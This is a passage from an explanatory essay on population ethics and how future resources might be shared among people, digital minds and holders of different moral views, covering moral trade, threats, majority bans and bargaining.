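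Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore regard the easygoing bounded view as a narrow and implausible subset of the possible views. That seems fair for the formulas they consider, though common sense may not follow any formula at such scales. Someone can be confident that common-sense utopia is close to ideal without being able to say how many galaxies of suffering would cancel it out.

### "Good" as what I and those close to me want

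In a footnote to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some people reject the idea of impartial goodness. When such a person calls a future good, they mean only that it contains what they want for themselves and the people they love. Abundance could provide nearly all of that, and arguments about the trillions of people not yet born would be irrelevant to them unless they cared about those people.

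This defence is almost impossible to refute, but it supports a different conclusion from that of the argument from abundance. If only my family and friends matter, a future in which they thrive and everyone else starves is also near-best. The fact that almost everyone receives enough (premise 4) would add nothing to the value of the outcome. Someone who thinks the strangers' starvation makes that future much worse already cares about more than their own family and friends.

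The view also gives people no common standard for judging the future. A dictator could be right to call the future near-best while a prisoner is right to call the same future terrible. An optimist who tells strangers that "the future will go well" presumably means more than "the future will go well for me".

A milder version is that communities may favour their own members, much as governments spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar principles to justify oppressing other groups. They also point out that a principle based on social ties might include our AI advisers and assistants, since we could have closer ties to them than to people on the other side of the world.

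### Averaging over several moral views

Few people should be certain about any of these views. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore work through an example in which someone considers three utilitarian views equally likely. On the first, value has no limits; on the second, it has an upper and a lower limit; and on the third, it has only an upper limit, so suffering can become enormously bad.

| Future | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
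|---|---|---|---|
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.533. On this calculation, it is mostly-great but far from near-best.

But the calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which the views themselves don't require. Each view fixes only the ratios between its own figures, so we can multiply any column by a positive number without changing which choice is best on that view.

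If we instead make the gap between the worst and best feasible futures equal on every view, the value of common-sense utopia falls to 40 per cent of the best. Most of the range of the view with only an upper limit lies below extinction, so its values above extinction become too small to affect the average much.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest another method, which compares the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the no-limits and upper-limit-only views, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both, which requires multiplying the no-limits column by 10,000. Each good future seems to be equally good on the two views with an upper limit, so their columns stay as they are. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000, 1 and 1 on the three views, and common-sense utopia is worth 1, 0.8 and 0.8. Averaged across the three views, common-sense utopia has 0.026 per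 cent of the value of the best feasible future.

The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious plan gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of a near-best future and 5 per cent of extinction. An ambitious plan gives a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of a dystopia. If the near-best future is worth 1 and the dystopia has the worst feasible value, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction on the original scale, but about ten times as good as the cautious plan on the pairwise scale. Under a statistical method that gives each view's scores the same spread, the plans are nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

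Moorhouse and MacAskill think the original scale is implausible because it depends on how big the universe happens to be. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the original scale would then have had to give the no-limits view less than a billionth of its previous weight. It is strange for a view on which size matters to lose influence because there is more space.

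They don't claim to have found the right method, but they think the fairest ones give fussy views more influence than easygoing ones. They also mention the reply that someone who holds a no-limits view and doesn't know what the universe is like would most want influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. If that person gave up influence in other worlds to get it, they would have little in ours.

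### Surveys on population size and ideal futures

Laypeople don't seem to share Narveson's neutrality. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated the effect of adding one more person. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Participants thus thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal (*Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*), has only weak confidence in this result because he expects the answers to depend on which other populations people could choose.

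But people don't always prefer a larger happy population either. When Caviola and colleagues asked 402 participants to choose between happy civilisations of different sizes, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million. The researchers didn't specify whether other civilisations existed, and some participants worried about overcrowding even though the researchers had ruled it out.

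*The Long-Term Future*, a survey of 403 college-educated Americans, found a similar preference. Participants had just read a passage arguing that we should create as many good lives as we can without making existing people worse off, but their average answer slightly favoured a civilisation of one billion people per generation over an equally happy one of ten billion. Another 125 of the 403 had no preference. Of the 74 who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, many cited resources or crowding, although the question had ruled these out. Seventy-five participants strongly hoped that humanity would spread to other solar systems, but only one of them said this was because more people would get to exist.

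These answers come closer to a bounded view than to a linear one, which supports the optimist's case. But Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people preferred a longer human history with fewer people alive at once, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years. Satisfying everyone now alive would not guarantee that humanity lasts that long.

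People give suffering extra weight, but nowhere near enough to make one bad star system decisive. When Caviola and colleagues described happiness and suffering as mild and equally intense, participants said on average that about 62 per cent of people had to be happy for a world to be better than nothing. That fits joint counting with suffering weighted about one and a half times as heavily as happiness, though the question was about a world of 1,000 people. When happiness and suffering were extreme, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, which campaigns to minimise suffering, cites a survey of 14,866 people in which about a third ranked "minimizing suffering" as the most important aim for a future civilisation.

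People also disagree about the ideal society. Fernando reports in *Profiles of an Ideal Society* that most participants in Australia, China, Britain and the United States favoured one of four types of utopia: modern green, primitivist, futurist or religious. Someone with a religious ideal might think a society that lets everyone choose for themselves is far from the best.

These opinions may be unstable. Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes experiments on Parfit's question about how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose most people. Participants at first focused on the immediate deaths, so the difference between losing most people and losing everyone seemed relatively small. Minor changes to the question made more of them think about the long future that extinction would prevent. People's reluctance to gamble common-sense utopia for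 something better might shift just as easily, so it is weak support for an easygoing view.

### What an optimist has to believe

An optimist who thinks satisfying everyone is nearly the best outcome needs a reason to believe that almost nothing is lost if vast numbers of happy people never exist. A strict person-affecting view gives one, but it also implies that we have almost no reason to protect distant generations. Another possible reason is that the value of the difference humanity makes has an upper limit, but that limit must be low enough for one solar system to reach nine-tenths of it. The optimist must also either rule out widespread suffering or accept that enough happiness elsewhere can cancel it. If people's wants have been engineered, the optimist must also explain why satisfying those wants makes a good life.

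The optimist also needs to be very confident in the easygoing view. Suppose universal satisfaction is worth 1 on that view and practically 0 on a fussy one. If the views are scaled so that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on both, the optimist must be at least 90 per cent confident in the easygoing view for universal satisfaction to count as near-best. If that difference is 10,000 times as large on the fussy view, as in the pairwise comparison, the optimist needs to be about 99.999 per cent confident.

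## Working out whether a division of resources can close the gap

A world that only satisfied the people alive would leave almost all reachable resources unused, which on a fussy moral view wastes nearly everything. An optimist can accept this and propose dividing the resources. If everyone's own wants took very little to meet, people could set that little aside and devote the rest to more demanding ideals. Abundance would make the division a small sacrifice, but people would still have to agree on it, and somebody would have to enforce it for as long as the resources lasted.

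### Ideals that cost little

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) call values *resource-satiable* if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. A basic income is one example, since a rich enough economy could pay everyone a good one with a few per cent of its output.

If a poor country gives 0.1 per cent of its output to foreigners, the gift is too small to matter much, but an extremely rich country could give everyone on Earth an excellent life with the same share. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that in a rich enough world, it matters most that the powerful give something, however small. They call this *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive number.

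In one example, a planner cares mostly about people's taste for meat and very slightly about animals. While the economy is small, the planner allows factory farms because they make meat cheap. Once people are rich enough, even this slight concern leads the planner to discourage factory farming. So far, though, factory farming has spread as the world has grown richer.

Bostrom and colleagues also limit the idea to values that nobody opposes except on grounds of cost. Keeping a dying language alive would qualify, but a ban on eating meat would not, because many people want to eat meat.

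### Three ways to share with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to *super-beneficiaries*, beings that get far more welfare than a human from the same resources, and compare three policies. For the table, suppose that digital super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as humans do.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | Value by an ordinary human standard | Value on the total view |
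|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | over 90% | 99.99% |

The "over 90 per cent" figure is doubtful because, if the curvature is 1, a 0.01 per cent share could give people as little as a third of the attainable benefit.

Policy C is a good bargain for both sides as long as neither knows who will prevail. If one side would otherwise take everything, and each has an even chance of winning, each expects about half of what it wants without an agreement. Policy C gives both much more. Humans would do better to refuse only if their chance of winning were above 90 per cent, or above a third if their share under the policy is worth only a third of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom add that such a compromise should include strong measures against creating miserable minds, even if these leave humans somewhat worse off.

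Shulman and Bostrom think the bargain would be harder to keep than to describe. Suppose digital minds can vote and can copy themselves. A million minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber humanity after 13 months, and could then vote to take back humanity's 0.01 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates a mind might have to set aside enough money to support it, or share their own vote with their copies. They test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans who could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They also worry that equal payments to everyone could fall below what a human needs to survive. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that unequal payments need not be unfair, since many welfare states already pay more to disabled people.

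Another safeguard would be to design most digital minds to want to protect the humans' share. Shulman and Bostrom note that societies already support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their parents' privileges. Shulman and Bostrom answer that digital minds have no natural default preferences, so programmers have to give them some. That is true, but it doesn't follow that programmers may choose whichever preferences suit humans.

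### The Milky Way and the other galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe dividing resources between people who think common-sense utopia is nearly ideal and people who hold the total view. If the first group turned the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and the second filled every other reachable galaxy with as much happiness as possible, each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

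Suppose 99 per cent of people belong to the first group and 1 per cent to the second, and everyone starts with an equal claim to the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Without trade, the minority would control 200 million galaxies and achieve about 1 per cent of what it values. Most people in the majority have no use for distant galaxies, so they might trade their claims to them for the minority's claims to the Milky Way, or for goods they could enjoy soon. The minority could then achieve nearly 100 per cent of what it values, and the majority would have given up almost nothing it values.

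The trade works because the groups care about different things. Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that on the total view it doesn't matter where or when good lives happen, so its supporters could wait for resources in remote galaxies. People might also differ over which natural resources they value and how much risk they accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

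Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a compromise is the most likely route to a mostly-great future if easygoing views are wrong. It would not require most people to share the correct moral view. They consider cases in which as few as one person in a million does, or about 8,000 people today, and those people have their share of power and act on what they believe.

### What moral trade needs

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better as a result.

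People who disagree completely about one subject can trade if they agree about another. Ord imagines two colleagues about to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

Few people make such trades now, and Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat. She could ask him for a deposit that he would lose if he cheated. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and no contract can settle that. Legal doubts can get in the way too. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge offered to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

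Advanced AI could make agreements much easier to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman describe *treaty bots*, AI systems that two rivals build or inspect together and trust to carry out a deal. The scheme fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help people reach agreements.

Enforcement of the division would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose digital minds live a thousand times faster than humans, and a war or revolution happens once every hundred of their subjective years. A human who lived for 80 years would have to keep their share through 800 upheavals.

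Moral trade also needs many people to have power. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct moral view and would act on it. If ten randomly chosen people controlled everything, there would be a 1 per cent chance that any of them held that view. If ten thousand did, at least one would almost certainly hold it. People who win enormous power are unlikely to be a random sample, which probably lowers the chance.

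### Ideals that compete for the same resources

Trade helps much less when both sides hold linear views, because each side values an extra galaxy as much as the last one. Suppose each controls half the galaxies, and whatever one side builds is worthless to the other. Each then gets 50 per cent of what it wants. Any galaxy that changes hands helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the result depends almost entirely on who owned what at the start.

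Two sides can do better than an even split if they find something that both value. One side might care only about bliss and the other only about wisdom. If they could build a society with 90 per cent as much bliss as a society of the same size devoted to bliss, and 90 per cent as much wisdom as one devoted to wisdom, both would get 90 per cent instead of 50. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would often work for linear views, because the most efficient way to produce one good is unlikely to produce much of another. Similar ideals can be even harder to combine than very different ones. For example, two people who want everybody to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

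Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a more hopeful case. A million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with copies of themselves or with something that everyone values a thousandth as much. Acting alone, everyone chooses copies. If they all agree to choose the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

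The agreement benefits each owner only if the number of owners, multiplied by the relative value of the shared good, is greater than 1. Here that means more than 1,000 owners. If ten people owned all the galaxies, each would still prefer copies. Each owner would also gain by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it, so it needs enforcing. Forethought tentatively concludes that people should spread power fairly widely and get better at coordinating.

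Even then, the outcome would be close to the best only if the thing that everyone values happens to be what matters most.

### Threats

Bargaining between people with different values also lets them threaten one another. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he agrees, Alice uses the resources for things he thinks are worthless. Either way, he would probably prefer that she had never been there to bargain with.

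A few threats could ruin the future if people carry them out. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on the worst things they can create and the other 99 per cent on the best. If bads and goods weigh equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, which is 2 points below the maximum of 100. If bads weigh 10 times as much, the total is 89, just short of near-best. If they weigh 100 times as much, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than extinction.

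The table gives their view of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

| Correct moral view | Some people carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on value, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but with bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit on value, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
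| Linear | Unlikely, unless others want compatible things | Unlikely, unless others want compatible things |

The last column is generous, since people could cause a great deal of suffering through cruelty or neglect without threatening anyone.

Paying people to behave well can encourage threats. Ord notes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. He isn't very worried, because people would stop making such offers if they found the offers did more harm than good. His reasoning doesn't apply to threats, because a victim can't prevent someone else from making one.

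Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that existing laws against blackmail, an obvious remedy, don't rule out every threat of this kind, and the line may be hard to draw objectively. They also say they haven't studied the problem closely. Researchers have published little about it, partly because they fear that publicity could make threats more common. Greater wisdom might not help either. Forethought told a reader that blackmail could persist even if there were objective moral truths, because many people might still not act on them.

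### Majority bans

A majority could also forbid what a minority values most, even if allowing it would take nothing from the majority. Most rich countries criminalise distributing MDMA and psychedelics, which some people value highly and which Moorhouse and MacAskill think are arguably not very harmful to society. In the galaxy example, the 99 per cent might find a universe full of blissful digital minds grotesque and vote to ban it. The minority would then get nothing it valued, even though it legally owned 200 million galaxies.

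*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about existing institutions. It argues that even in the far future, democracies can redistribute wealth peacefully, correct their mistakes and make room for reasonable disagreement. Constitutional rights could protect a minority's galaxies, just as they now protect its churches.

But no workable division could allow everything. A rule that let each group do as it liked with its own galaxies would let someone fill one with tortured minds. People therefore have to agree on which acts harm somebody and which merely offend, and they disagree about that now. Those who think settling other stars is a catastrophe would not accept the galaxy division on any terms.

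### When to bargain

The same two groups can reach very different agreements depending on when they bargain. Suppose one group gets 90 per cent of what it wants from a comfortable life, which takes 0.01 per cent of all resources. The remaining 10 per cent is proportional to the share of resources it owns, *s*. The other group is altruistic, and what it achieves is proportional to its share, 1 − *s*.

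A standard model called *Nash bargaining* predicts that they will choose the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, compared with having no agreement. If they bargain while each could still end up with nothing, they maximise

(0.9 + 0.1*s*) × (1 − *s*),

where *s* is at least 0.01 per cent. The product is largest when *s* is as small as possible, so the altruists get 99.99 per cent, as the super-beneficiaries do under policy C.

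If they wait until the first group is rich enough to have its comfortable life with or without a deal, that group gains only 0.1*s* from an agreement, and the product 0.1*s* × (1 − *s*) is largest when *s* is a half. The altruists can no longer offer the first group a comfortable life in exchange, so they lose about half of what they could have had, while the first group goes from 90 to 95 per cent of what it wants.

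An early deal depends on people being unsure whether they will be rich, because those who expect to be will want to wait. Bostrom and colleagues compare sharing the gains from AI to buying insurance, since nobody yet knows who will build the most advanced systems. They think the same applies to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

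Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to share some future resources while neither knows which will dominate. It points out that people may have to make some deals before they have had time to reflect seriously. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that someone who would care much more about resources if a particular moral view proved correct could trade for more influence in that case. An AI that both sides trust would judge whether the view is correct.

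A commenter on a forum post of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* preferred a different bargain, in which the United States and China would build one superintelligence together and direct it towards what is good. The commenter feared that rival powers in space would otherwise fight, threaten each other and waste resources in a race for territory. A shared system would remove that rivalry, but the outcome would then depend entirely on the system having the right idea of what is good.

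Agreeing early can also lock in mistakes, and Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific, permanent choices soon. Groups could reduce this risk by agreeing early only on their shares, leaving each group free to decide later how to use its own.

### Judging a proposed division

In the same paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three possible minimum claims for humanity, starting with the one they find easiest to defend. The first is that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life, the second is that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and the third is that existing humanity should control a substantial share of those resources, such as 10 per cent.

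A quadrillionth of 10²² stars for each person is ten million stars. For 8 billion people, that is 0.0008 per cent of the total, less than a tenth of what policy C would give them. A 10 per cent share would leave 90 per cent of the resources for the total view, just enough for a near-best future if nothing went wrong.

A person judging these or any other proposed shares should check several things:

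- **What the minimum guarantees.** A share of resources grows with the economy, and a fixed payment doesn't.
- **Who has a claim.** Bostrom and colleagues point out that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of disaster, so fairness requires that she share the benefits. Animals and minds that don't exist yet can't bargain, so somebody has to represent them.
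- **What each group would do with twice as much.** If the answer is "very little", there is room for trade. If every group would find good uses for it, the division mostly decides who loses.
- **Which acts it forbids.** It should stop people from creating suffering to extort resources, without letting the majority ban whatever it finds strange.
- **Who could break it.** An agreement that depends on humans being strong enough to punish violations will fail once they are not.
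- **How people could correct it.** A division that later generations can change too easily won't protect the weaker side, and one that nobody can change will preserve its authors' mistakes.
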